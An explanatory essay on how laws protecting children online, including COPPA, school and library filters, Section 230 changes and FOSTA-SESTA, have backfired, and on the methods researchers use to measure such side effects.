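# How laws to protect children and other users online have backfired, and what could recur in AI rules

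## What these laws do and how their side effects are measured

Governments regulate online services to keep children away from pornography, stop traffickers from advertising their victims and, more recently, control how AI chatbots respond to people in distress. Few people dispute these aims, but some of the laws have hurt the people they were meant to protect. Suppose a law makes website owners liable for posts that encourage suicide. The owner of a small support forum, who cannot read every message in time, closes it, and its members lose a place where they helped one another when they were struggling.

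A law backfires if it leaves the people it protects, or others, worse off in a way its authors did not intend. Critics of online safety laws often run this together with weaker complaints, and it helps to keep four outcomes apart:

- The law has little effect. Services ignore it or users get round it, and the activity goes on much as before. This is a failure, but it need not leave anyone worse off.
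- The activity moves to another site, another app or offline. This is displacement, and whether it does damage depends on the destination. A teenager who leaves a moderated platform for an unmoderated one may be in more danger; one who leaves for a group chat with school friends may be in less.
- The law harms the group it protects, for instance by closing a help-seeking channel, meaning a service, forum or person to which someone in difficulty turns for information or support.
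- The law harms bystanders. When American states began to require age checks for pornography, the website Pornhub blocked most of those states entirely, adults included, as Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, describe.

A single law can have several of these outcomes and still achieve part of its aim. Different outcomes also require different evidence. Traffic figures can show whether an activity continued or moved, but not whether people were harmed or helped. Brown and colleagues, who measured browsing time in detail, say they cannot tell whether anyone was better off for browsing less.

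### The legal tools

Lawmakers mostly rely on liability, age checks, account bans and filtering.

Liability for what users post exposes a service to lawsuits or prosecution over material it hosts but did not write. The American law FOSTA-SESTA imposed such liability for sex trafficking in 2018. Congress is considering going further with a bill that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. In November 2026 its sponsors were trying to pass it as part of the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Under such laws, the service has to judge which posts are too risky to keep. It loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless post but may lose a great deal by leaving up a harmful one, so it has reason to delete more than the law requires,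 which is called over-compliance.

Age checks restrict who can see material, rather than the material itself. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. It includes age verification, in which the user typically uploads an identity document or enters credit card details, and estimates based on the user's face or behaviour. A site has to check everyone to identify the minors, so adults also lose time and privacy.

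An account ban prohibits people below a certain age from holding an account, as Australia does with social media for under-16s. Enforcing it depends on age assurance. Mandatory filtering requires an intermediary, such as a library or an internet provider, to block material before it reaches the user. How well filtering works depends on the software or the blocklist, and some harmful pages still get through while some useful ones are blocked.

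The tools also differ in reach. *Fighting Crime Online*, a Communications of the ACM opinion column in favour of court-ordered site blocking, points out that American liability law does not reach websites abroad. But a domestic internet provider can block a foreign site without anyone arresting its owner or seizing its servers.

### Section 230

In the United States, the central law on online services' liability for what their users post is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It forbids courts to treat an online service, or one of its users, as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a member of a forum libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the member but generally not the forum. Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Services are therefore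 usually not liable for leaving a post up or taking it down.

The shield covers only content created by others. A service that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing material is not shielded for it. The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, the section's official text, also contains exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and, since April 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. Courts have otherwise read the shield broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it bars suits over a publisher's traditional editorial decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, and other courts widely adopted that reading.

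People have long disagreed about the results of Section 230. In its analysis *Section 230 Of The Federal Communications Decency Act Of 1996* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credits the law with letting search engines and social media flourish, but says it has also shielded platforms from liability in cases "that shock the conscience".

Narrowing the shield does not by itself make a service liable, because a plaintiff must still win under some other law that prohibits the conduct. For this reason, *Section 230* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, warns that it is hard to predict how services will respond. Some may remove anything that might fall within a new exception. Others may carry on as before if they think lawsuits are unlikely or the business is worth the risk. Some observers expect services to stop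 moderating altogether, because court decisions from before 1996 suggested that a service that did not moderate was safer from lawsuits. The same exception could therefore lead one company to remove too much and another too little.

Section 230 also matters because it can end a case early. The First Amendment protects many editorial decisions too, but a court has to examine the speech in question before ruling that it does, which takes time and money. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made an early end less certain. It held that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta therefore could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to apply it. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc,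 2026) reports that about 2,400 suits over social media addiction went ahead, and that the court did not decide whether Section 230 bars them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the ruling. Writing for the group in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) argues that it will burden small services as well as large ones. If she is right, the expense of a lawsuit could lead a small forum to over-comply even where it would have won.

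It is doubtful that the shield covers AI chatbots, since the company's own system composes the answer. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Section 230 Reform* that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has publicly said he believes the shield does not extend to generative AI.

### An accounting of responses

To find out what a law did to an activity, one can start with the amount of it before the law, in hours or visits, and ask what became of each hour. Brown and colleagues distinguish four possibilities. Noncompliance is time that people already spent on services that ignore the law, and go on spending there. Circumvention is time that users still spend on services that obey the law, by evading the restriction. Substitution is time that moves from services that obey to services that do not. Cessation is time that people no longer spend on the activity. Together they account for the whole:

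activity before the law = noncompliance + circumvention + substitution + cessation

In a hypothetical state, residents spend 100 hours a week on two websites, 60 on site A and 40 on site B. After the state passes an age-check law, site A blocks everyone in the state and site B does nothing. Some weeks later, residents spend 25 hours a week on site A by evading the block, and 55 on site B. The 40 hours already spent on site B count as noncompliance, the 25 hours on site A as circumvention, the 15 hours added to site B as substitution, and the 20 hours no longer spent on either site as cessation.

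Someone who looked only at site A would see its traffic fall by 58 percent and might call the law a great success, but the activity as a whole has fallen by 20 percent. The gap can be even larger in real data. Brown and colleagues found that time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent in the affected states, while time on all adult sites fell by only 8 percent.

The scheme has two weak points. First, if site A checks ages instead of blocking everyone, some of its remaining traffic comes from adults who passed the check. The law intends this, so that traffic needs a separate entry. Second, the hours counted as cessation include any that moved somewhere the researcher cannot see, such as a private messaging group outside the data.

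Researchers who study online crime call large-scale substitution the "hydra effect". The Communications of the ACM column uses the term for cases in which a closed site's users and content move to existing or new sites faster than the authorities can close those. Its examples include the drug market Silk Road, the advertising site Backpage and Kino.to, an illegal streaming service whose closure did not increase legal film viewing. The Kino.to result is weaker evidence than it looks, since people may have watched fewer pirated films without paying for others. The effect is not inevitable, and depends largely on how many substitutes remain easy to reach. According to the same column, blocking one piracy site, The Pirate Bay, had little effect on legal viewing, but blocking many sites at once reduced piracy and increased legal viewing.

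### Comparing places with and without a law

A before-and-after count cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of other events in the same months, such as school holidays, a rival app becoming popular, or a scandal that drives users away. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls arguably the most popular design for studies in which the researcher cannot assign the law at random.

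Take the invented state again, where activity fell from 100 hours to 80, and add a neighbouring state without the law.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| State without the law | 120 | 112 | −8 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −12 |

The neighbouring state lost 8 hours without a law. If the first state would also have lost 8 hours without its law, it would have ended at 92. It ended at 80, so the law accounts for 12 of the 20 lost hours. A careful study applies the same correction to every line of the accounting above.

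The estimate depends on what economists call the parallel trends assumption, that without the law the average gap between the two groups would have stayed the same, here at 20 hours. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers check whether the gap was steady before the law. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that data from before a policy frequently show trends that are hard to square with the assumption, especially over long periods. Even a gap that was steady before the law might have changed later without it. The estimate also depends on whether the two states are assumed to change by the same number of hours or by the same percentage. If both would have lost the same percentage, the first would have ended at 93.3 hours, and the estimate becomes 13.3 hours.

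States also tend to adopt such laws one after another. A state whose law is already in force makes a poor comparison for the next one, because its residents may still be adjusting. Brown and colleagues therefore compare each state only with states where the block never began or had not yet begun, from 16 weeks before the state's block to 8 weeks after.

When a single country or state adopts a law, there may be no one neighbour similar enough to compare it with. Researchers can instead build a synthetic control, which *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) defines as a weighted average of places without the law, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. They choose the weights so that the average matches the affected place before the law. In an early application, Abadie and two co-authors used the method to study California's 1988 tobacco control program.

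Suppose that activity in country L stood at 70 and then 81 in the two years before its law. Country P had 40 and 48, country Q had 80 and 92. Neither resembles L, but a quarter of P plus three quarters of Q gives exactly 70 and 81. In the year after the law P has 52 and Q has 100, so the synthetic country stands at 0.25 × 52 + 0.75 × 100 = 88. Country L has 79. The estimated effect is a fall of 9. (Two years of data would be far too few in practice, because a match over so short a period can easily be luck.)

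Abadie sets out conditions for trusting such a result, and most of them apply to difference-in-differences as well. Online laws strain several:

- Some comparable places must be without a similar law. As more states and countries copy one another, fewer remain.
- Nobody should react in advance. A website that shuts down a month before the deadline makes the period "before the law" useless as a baseline, unless the researcher moves the starting date back.
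- The law should not affect the comparison places. If a company changes its service worldwide because of one state's law, the other states feel the change too, and the estimate usually comes out too small.
- The effect must be large relative to the ordinary ups and downs of the figures. A serious harm to a few hundred people can vanish in the statistics of a whole state, so a finding of "no effect" there is weak evidence that nobody was hurt.

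### What surveys, searches and browsing records can show

Surveys of affected people are often the only source of information on harm. They can establish where people went after a site closed, why, and whether they felt less safe. But many begin after the law, so respondents have to recall how things were before, and they tend to reach people still in touch with the organisation running the survey. Without a comparison group, they cannot show how much of any change the law caused. A survey taken before a law takes effect can support a prediction about its effects but cannot measure them. For example, Thurman and Obster (2021), in *The regulation of internet pornography*, surveyed under-18s to judge whether age-check laws were likely to work. The UK Parliament had passed such a law in 2017, but it never took effect.

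Search data are free, quick to get and available for every state. Google Trends, the most common source, reports relative interest in a search term, so it can show that interest in one site fell while interest in another rose, but not how many hours people moved between them. It also assigns searches to places by network address, so it misses people who evade a local block, and they can appear to have stopped using the blocked site.

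Browsing panels avoid both problems. The panel that Brown and colleagues used follows about 550,000 American devices whose owners have agreed to install tracking software. It records the minutes spent on each site and a fixed home location for each device. However, it misses private browsing windows, 87 percent of its devices are desktop computers although most pornography use happens on phones, and people may behave differently when they know the software is recording them.

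The panel also contains no devices that belong to minors. Studies of child-protection laws often lack data on children because researchers need parents' permission to track or question them, and children may not answer frankly about things they are not allowed to do. Data on adults may not show how minors respond. In this panel, people aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers would also cut back little. But desktop computers in households with children showed a larger drop than those in households without, which suggests the opposite. Brown and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

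Account bans also complicate measurement because they give children a reason to pose as adults. A platform's own count of underage users falls both when children leave and when they claim to be older.

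## Two early American laws: the age limit of 13 and library filters

American children were giving websites false ages long before Australia banned under-16s from social media, largely because of how companies responded to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a privacy law Congress passed in 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, wrote the detailed rule and enforces it. Lawmakers wanted to keep children's details from marketers and from strangers who might harm them, and to give parents a say in what companies could learn about their children.

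### Why platforms banned under-13s

COPPA covers commercial websites and services aimed at children under 13, and any other commercial service with "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. These services must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from the child. The law doesn't forbid children to use websites, but opening an account nearly always involves personal information, so in practice a parent has to agree before a child can sign up.

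Sites built for children, such as Club Penguin and Neopets, either asked parents for consent, often by credit card, or cut features to make compliance easier. Most general-audience sites banned under-13s, as boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011) describe in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*. Consent is expensive to obtain and hard to verify, and mistakes can bring fines and bad publicity. Facebook therefore asked new users for a date of birth and turned away anyone whose answer put them under 13. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said COPPA was the only reason for the ban. The ban was over-compliance, because the law allowed sites to accept children with a parent's consent.

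The ban also suited platforms because a child who entered an earlier birth year could still get an account. The platform then had no actual knowledge of the child's age, so the duty to get parental consent did not apply. Facebook did delete underage accounts, 20,000 a day according to a member of its advisory board, but the law gave it little reason to look for them.

### Parents who helped their children lie

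In July 2011, boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents who had a child aged 10 to 14 at home. They drew the sample from an opt-in online panel and weighted it to match the national population of such parents. Among parents of 10-year-olds, 19 percent said the child had a Facebook account, compared with 32 percent for 11-year-olds and 55 percent for 12-year-olds. In every age group, at least 82 percent of parents with a child on Facebook knew at the time that the child was signing up. Of those who knew that their child had joined before turning 13, 68 percent had helped create the account.

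Of the parents who helped, 90 percent said that Facebook had an age limit, but parents rarely connected it with data collection. Asked why the limit existed, they most often answered "I don't know". Others mentioned maturity, adult content or predators, and only two mentioned privacy. About a third of those who knew of a minimum age thought it was a recommendation. A parent who thinks of the limit as being like a film rating will see little harm in overriding it for a sensible 11-year-old. But the false birth date removed COPPA's protection, because the site collected the child's data without consent and the parent lost the option of inspecting and deleting it.

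It is harder to say whether the ban left children worse off overall. It probably kept some of them off social networks. EU Kids Online, a European survey that boyd and colleagues cite, found that under-13s were generally more likely to use social networks in countries where the leading network had no age limit. In an American survey by the Pew Research Center, 45 percent of 12-year-olds who were online used a social network, compared with 82 percent of 13-year-olds. The parents in the 2011 survey reported a much smaller increase at 13, from 55 to 69 percent, which was less than the increase between 11 and 12.

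Eighty-nine percent of the parents surveyed wanted a minimum age for Facebook, on average almost 15, but only 18 percent wanted the government to require one by law. The survey is good evidence that children commonly got around Facebook's age limit and that parents helped them. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same children would have fared if Facebook had asked their parents for consent.

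### How false ages exposed other children

A false birth date stays with the account, so a girl who joins at 10 and claims to be 13 is listed as 18 when she is 15. In 2012, she would have lost Facebook's protections for minors three years early. At the time, Facebook left users under 18 out of the results when strangers searched for members by school, and it showed strangers little more than a minor's name, photo and gender.

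When a pupil gives a false age online, her classmates could lose much of their privacy too, as Dey, Ding and Ross (2013) demonstrated in *The High-School Profiling Attack*. Pupils tend to befriend one another, so if a few accounts with false ages reveal their school and friend lists, people who appear on several of those lists probably attend the same school. The inference can also identify the school of pupils who gave their true age.

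The researchers tested this on one small private high school, whose student list they had obtained to check the results. They identified 272 of 325 students with Facebook accounts, or 84 percent, and placed 250 of those 272 in the right school year. They also mistook 128 other people for current students, about half of whom had attended the school earlier. The 84 percent slightly overstates the method's success, because the researchers had found the 325 accounts largely with the same procedure. They identified 75 percent of all 362 students on the school's list.

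The study covered a single school, and it demonstrated a risk without looking for children who had been harmed in this way. It is also debatable how much of the risk COPPA caused. According to NYU-Poly's announcement of the research, *Online Privacy Laws Put Children at Greater Risk of Predators, Phishing*, the analysis "strongly suggests" that much less information would leak without the law. This is plausible if Facebook would otherwise have let younger children join under their true ages. If it had set a minimum age anyway, children would have lied about that too. Any age limit that relies on the user's word can have the same side effect. Dey and colleagues still want governments to protect children's privacy, but they argue that lawmakers should consider leaks to outsiders as well as collection by the platform.

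### The YouTube settlement

In 2013 the FTC expanded the definition of personal information to include "persistent identifiers", such as the number in a cookie that lets a company recognise the same device on different sites. Advertisers use these identifiers to match ads to viewers. A free video service has no easy way to get a parent's consent, so the change came close to banning personalised advertising on children's videos.

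YouTube continued such advertising. Fairplay, an advocacy group that had asked the FTC to investigate, complains in *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* that Google, YouTube's parent company, told the agency YouTube was not for children while charging premium prices for ads on children's channels. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle the FTC's charges. From January 2020 creators had to label children's videos "made for kids", and YouTube switched off personalised ads on those videos, along with features such as playlists and subscriber notifications.

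*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect with difference-in-differences, comparing channels that made children's videos with those that did not, among 5,066 leading American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. In the published version, children's channels produced 18 percent less content after the change, and their views fell by 20 percent. The share of original material fell by 9 percent, as creators reused more old footage, and manual captioning fell by 28 percent.

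In the 2024 draft, the quarter of children's channels with the fewest subscribers lost 36 percent of their views, while the largest quarter had no measurable loss. Lower revenue is one likely cause, since ad prices fell by 60 to 90 percent for some creators who had tried turning off personalised ads. Losing personal features probably also hurt little-known channels, because viewers had fewer ways to come across them. The researchers could not separate these two causes because YouTube made both changes on the same day.

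The estimates could be too low or too high. The researchers sampled only channels that were still large after the settlement, so they may have missed some of the worst losses. Advertisers who left children's videos may also have moved their spending to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the gap. The pandemic began two months after the changes took effect, which is a further complication. The effect on views weakened from autumn 2020, although the output of new videos stayed low.

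It is uncertain whether children lost anything by this. If the missing videos were poor or habit-forming, having fewer of them might be a gain, depending on what children did instead. Johnson and colleagues did not measure what children did instead, or the value of the added privacy. The best argument that children did lose something is that educational channels, which made up 27 percent of the children's channels in the sample, saw declines of similar size. The harm to small creators is clearer, though they had no part in the dispute between the FTC and YouTube over data that YouTube had collected.

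Some of the blame may lie with the settlement or YouTube rather than the law. Johnson and colleagues note that switching off every personal feature may have gone further than COPPA requires. Collins points out in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that parts of the settlement went beyond the law. The Center for Digital Democracy, another advocacy group, argues that Google chose to comply in a way that put the burden on independent creators.

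The new labels also allowed misreporting, now about videos instead of users. The FTC later alleged that Disney had mislabeled some of its children's videos and that this led to unlawful data collection. Disney settled for $10 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice*.

### The case for COPPA and the later changes

COPPA's critics concede that it did some good. According to boyd and colleagues, it stopped some egregious data practices, and a Center for Media Education study a year after the law was enacted found that websites were collecting significantly less data about children. The law also lets the FTC act against practices that nobody foresaw in 1998. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2025) cites a case in which the government charged Amazon with keeping children's Alexa voice recordings forever. Repealing the parental consent requirement might have ended some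 of the lying about ages, but it would have removed the basis for such cases.

The FTC has instead tightened the rule. Under changes it finalised in January 2025, parents must opt in before a service can share a child's data for third-party advertising. The changes also bar companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and count biometric and government-issued identifiers as personal data, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

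Another change addresses false ages. Under COPPA, a site might have had to collect personal information to learn that a visitor was a child, but it could not lawfully collect that information from a child without a parent's consent. In February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not take action against general-audience services that collect information solely to check age. According to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026), these services must not use the information for anything else and may keep only what the check requires. COPPA's other duties still apply, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A platform that checks ages will therefore discover children whom it could previously treat as teenagers. It will have to obtain parental consent for them or shut them out, and shutting them out is still cheaper.

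State governments sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleging among other things that it had violated COPPA by relying on self-reported ages instead of more rigorous checks (Smalley, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*, 2026). In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether asking for a birth date is enough under COPPA.

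Parental consent is still popular with lawmakers. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, a House subcommittee put off a social media ban for children and advanced a bill based on parental consent. If platforms find consent as troublesome as they did after 1998, such a bill could lead them to ban children anyway.

### Filters in schools and libraries

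In December 2000, two years after COPPA, Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which required schools and libraries that received certain federal funds to install filtering software. The filters had to block obscenity, child pornography and material "harmful to minors", a standard that local communities set, according to PBS (2002). A federal court struck down the requirement for libraries in 2002, but the Supreme Court upheld it the following year. Nobody had challenged the requirement for schools, and 73 percent of schools had filters by 2002.

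Stricter filter settings usually block more harmful pages, but they also wrongly block more useful ones. Whether a stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how many extra useful pages it blocks for each additional harmful page it catches. Developers who train AI models to decline dangerous requests face a similar trade-off.

Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) measured this for the software of the time in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* They did the study for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, and published it in the medical journal JAMA. They imitated teenagers' searches, 24 on health topics and 6 for pornography, and sorted the results by hand or by type into 2,467 health pages, 516 pornographic pages and 1,004 others. They also listed 586 leading health sites for teenagers. They then tested six filters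 common in schools and libraries and one for home computers, each at two or three settings.

| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health information blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive (pornography only) | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 pornographic pages and 1,000 health pages. Moving from the least restrictive setting to the moderate one blocks 30 more pornographic pages, but also 36 more health pages. Moving to the most restrictive setting blocks only 10 more pornographic pages, but also another 190 health pages. One likely reason is that the least restrictive setting already targeted pornography, and the stricter ones mostly added other subjects.

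The balance looks even worse where few people seek out pornography. If a school's pupils open 1,000 health pages for every 20 pornographic ones, the most restrictive setting blocks 240 health pages and 18 pornographic pages. The least restrictive setting blocks almost as many pornographic pages, 17, but only 14 health pages.

Even the least restrictive setting blocked about 10 percent of the health pages that came up for certain search terms about sex or homosexuality, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". A teenager may not want to raise these subjects with a parent or a doctor. Richardson and colleagues cite research finding that about 40 percent of adolescents had looked online for information on sexual health.

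KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concludes that filters can block pornography without much loss of health information if they are not set at their most restrictive levels. On these figures, even the least restrictive setting would have blocked most pornography. But only one of the 20 school districts and library systems that the researchers polled used that setting, according to Kaiser Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*. The poll is tiny, but its result fits schools' incentives. A school may expect complaints if a pupil finds pornography, while a pupil who cannot open a page about contraception is unlikely to complain.

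The loss also affected some teenagers more than others, because those with a computer at home could look there instead. Richardson told the Associated Press (2002) that the people least likely to have internet access at home were also at highest risk for some of the medical problems they might want to read about.

The study counted blocked pages, but someone who runs into a blocked page may still find the answer on another. A searcher can usually click on the next result when a filter blocks one in 70, but some people may give up when it blocks a quarter of them. The researchers did not follow real teenagers to see how many gave up. Their percentages also describe products sold in 2002, so they cannot show how much health information school filters block today.

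## FOSTA-SESTA: the advertising market and law enforcement

After earlier laws on data and filters, Congress passed a law in 2018 to make websites liable for helping traffickers sell their victims. The law is the *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018), or FOSTA. Many people call it FOSTA-SESTA because the final package combined a House bill with a Senate one.

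Under federal law, it is sex trafficking to use force, fraud or coercion to make an adult sell sex, or to cause anyone under 18 to sell sex, with or without force. Adults who sell sex by choice are not trafficking victims, though prostitution is illegal everywhere in the United States except parts of Nevada. Ads for trafficking victims and for adults who sell sex by choice appear on the same websites. Justice Department officials quoted in *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, said that the ads rarely if ever indicate trafficking. Websites therefore have difficulty removing trafficking ads without also removing other ads for sex.

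### What the law changed

The law created a federal felony, which the D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, describes as owning, managing or operating an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the service contributed to sex trafficking. Anyone injured by one of these aggravated offences can sue. The felony covers prostitution in general, so the operator of a site for consenting adults can commit it even if no trafficking takes place.

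The law also narrowed Section 230, which protects websites from liability for users' posts. States can now prosecute websites for conduct that amounts to trafficking or to the new felony, and victims can sue under an older trafficking statute. However, the exception for victims' lawsuits applies only if the website's own conduct violated the federal criminal law on trafficking. This generally means the website knowingly assisted, supported or facilitated the crime.

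### The evidence against Backpage

Backpage, a classified advertising site launched in 2004, owed its leading position partly to an earlier crackdown. According to GAO, Craigslist was the main site for commercial sex ads until September 2010, when it removed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers then moved to Backpage. By 2015 Backpage had annual revenue of $135 million, according to *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022).

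The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs a national tip line, recorded an 846 percent rise in reports of suspected child sex trafficking in the first half of the 2010s. About three quarters of the reports from the public involved Backpage. These figures count reports rather than victims, and some of the rise may have occurred because the public was more aware of trafficking or because ads were easy to see on a well-known site.

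An 18-month Senate subcommittee investigation found more damaging evidence. Backpage had deleted words such as "lolita" and "little girl" from ads and then published the ads anyway. The deletions made the site look cleaner and the ads harder for police to recognise, but any child in the ads was still for sale. This evidence holds regardless of the number of victims, and it gave supporters of the law their best argument, that Section 230 had protected the site's owners from liability for hosting such ads.

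The House passed FOSTA-SESTA by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, according to JD Supra's *Senate Approves Online Human Trafficking Bill To Amend Section 230* (2018).

### Six weeks in 2018

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | The House passes the bill |
| March 21 | The Senate passes it |
| March 23 | Craigslist closes its personals section in the United States |
| April 6 | The Justice Department seizes Backpage |
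| April 11 | The President signs the bill into law |

Craigslist closed its personals section before the law was signed, so the signing date is a poor starting point for measuring the law's effects. The closure was arguably over-compliance. Ads for commercial sex dominated the section, but it also carried ordinary personal ads, and the law did not require a site to close everything.

The seizure of Backpage did not depend on the new law. Prosecutors charged seven people who had owned or run the site under older racketeering and money laundering laws, citing violations of Arizona's prostitution laws as the underlying crimes. They could not have charged the new felony, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for conduct that was legal when it occurred.

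Within two weeks, the country lost its two largest sites for commercial sex ads, one probably because of the bill and the larger one because of a separate prosecution. Both events were national, so researchers can't isolate the law's effect by comparing places that experienced only one of them. GAO concludes that nobody can trace the later changes in the market to either the seizure or the law. People who credit or blame FOSTA for everything that followed are therefore including the effects of a seizure that could have happened without it.

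### Where the advertisements went

Zeng and colleagues estimated the combined effect of the two shutdowns. Every American city lost both sites, so the study had no unaffected cities to compare with. Instead, it compared cities that had relied heavily on the two sites with cities that had used them less. For each of 153 cities with at least 100,000 residents, the researchers calculated the average monthly number of sex ads on Backpage and Craigslist before the shutdowns, per 100,000 residents. This "treatment intensity" ranged from about 430 to 37,000, with an average of about 5,400. Their main model is a form of difference-in-differences:

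outcome = β × treatment intensity × after + city effect + month effect + error

The variable "after" is 1 in the months after the shutdowns and 0 before. The city effect accounts for lasting differences between cities, and the month effect for changes common to all of them. β measures how much more an outcome changed in cities where the shutdowns removed more ads.

The company Marinus Analytics supplied daily counts of ads on 14 leading sites from November 2017 to October 2018. The model estimates that for each ad a city lost to the shutdowns, it gained 0.405 ads on the remaining sites (β = 0.405). By this estimate, a city that lost 8,000 ads per 100,000 residents would gain 3,240 on other sites, and a city that lost 2,000 would gain 810.

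That figure is an average over the whole period after the shutdowns, and the movement of ads to other sites grew over time. For every ad lost, other sites gained 0.08 ads in the first month, 0.30 in the second and 0.73 in the seventh. More than 75 percent of the increase went to offshore sites, beyond the reach of American law. Ads fell sharply in April 2018 and returned to near their earlier level within about six months, and separate data on the ten most popular sites show a similar pattern for visits.

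Backpage's users could easily move to other sites. In late April 2018, Google searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" more than quadrupled to their peak. Nearly all of the remaining sites in the data appeared among the top twenty results, and they looked and worked much like the old ones. Some operators also moved from the United States. One site changed its registration to Paris in March 2018, and another moved to Britain in August.

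The recovery may have been less complete than the totals suggest. The model's estimate is that other sites had replaced only about 73 percent of the lost ads after seven months, although the share was still rising. Ads are also an imperfect measure of the number of sellers, because one seller may have needed to advertise on several sites once the market had split. GAO cites reports that spam and scams increased on advertising sites after the seizure, perhaps because smaller sites could not afford Backpage's level of screening, so some of the new ads may have been fake. The return of visitors is better evidence that the trade survived, though the traffic data leave out Craigslist's personals.

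### Crime after the shutdowns

Zeng and colleagues used the same model to look for changes in crime, with monthly figures for 2017 and 2018.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the shutdowns |
|---|---|
| Recorded sex trafficking cases | −2.5% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers conclude that the shutdowns did not affect any of the four, most likely because the market moved quickly to other sites.

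The researchers describe their null results as precisely estimated, which is truer of the figure for rape than of those for trafficking and homicide. Given the standard errors, the data are also consistent with a rise or fall of about a quarter in recorded trafficking, or about a fifth in female homicides. The study could therefore have missed an effect on homicide as large as the 10 to 17 percent fall that an earlier study attributed to Craigslist's arrival. When the researchers added cities with 50,000 to 100,000 residents, the homicide estimate changed from a fall of 1.6 percent to a rise of 8.6 percent, still not distinguishable from zero. The homicide and rape figures also cover the whole population rather than just the small number of people who sell sex.

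The study also cannot detect harm or benefit unless it was greater in cities that had used the two sites more. If the law frightened traffickers equally in every city, for example, the month effect would absorb the whole change and β would not reflect it.

### The weakness of trafficking data

Trafficking is the outcome that mattered most to Congress, but it has the poorest data. The study takes its cases from a database that combines charity reports, police records and news stories, and contains about one case a month per million residents. Of the 146 cities in this part of the analysis, 55 recorded no cases in the two years, but that is weak evidence that they had no trafficking.

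Recorded cases also depend on how hard the authorities look. In October 2017 a national FBI operation raised the number so far above average that Zeng and colleagues left the month out. After Backpage closed, recorded cases could have stayed flat while trafficking increased, if victims became harder to find, or while it fell, if the police and charities were looking harder after so much publicity.

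Some cases do not involve a trafficker selling a victim. In *So Many Unanswered Empirical Questions About FOSTA*, the law scholar Eric Goldman quotes researchers who say that Congress did not envision young people who post ads themselves, often because they are homeless or short of money. The law counts a 16-year-old who does this as a trafficking victim, but removing a website does not provide a homeless teenager with housing.

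Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, says the 2022 study essentially found no benefits from the law. This fairly describes what the researchers measured, but the headline goes too far. The study estimated the effect of two shutdowns rather than the law, and its trafficking data cannot rule out either a substantial improvement or a worsening.

### A price rise that may mean fewer minors

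The best evidence that the law worked comes from *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a later study by the same three researchers and George Chen. It uses prices instead of recorded cases. After the bill passed, hourly prices for the youngest people on offer rose by 7 to 17 percent relative to prices for older people, depending on the method. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer minors were for sale.

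The paper's figures may change. It is a draft marked not for citation or distribution, and Zeng's CV at UC Davis (2024) still listed it as a working paper in August 2024.

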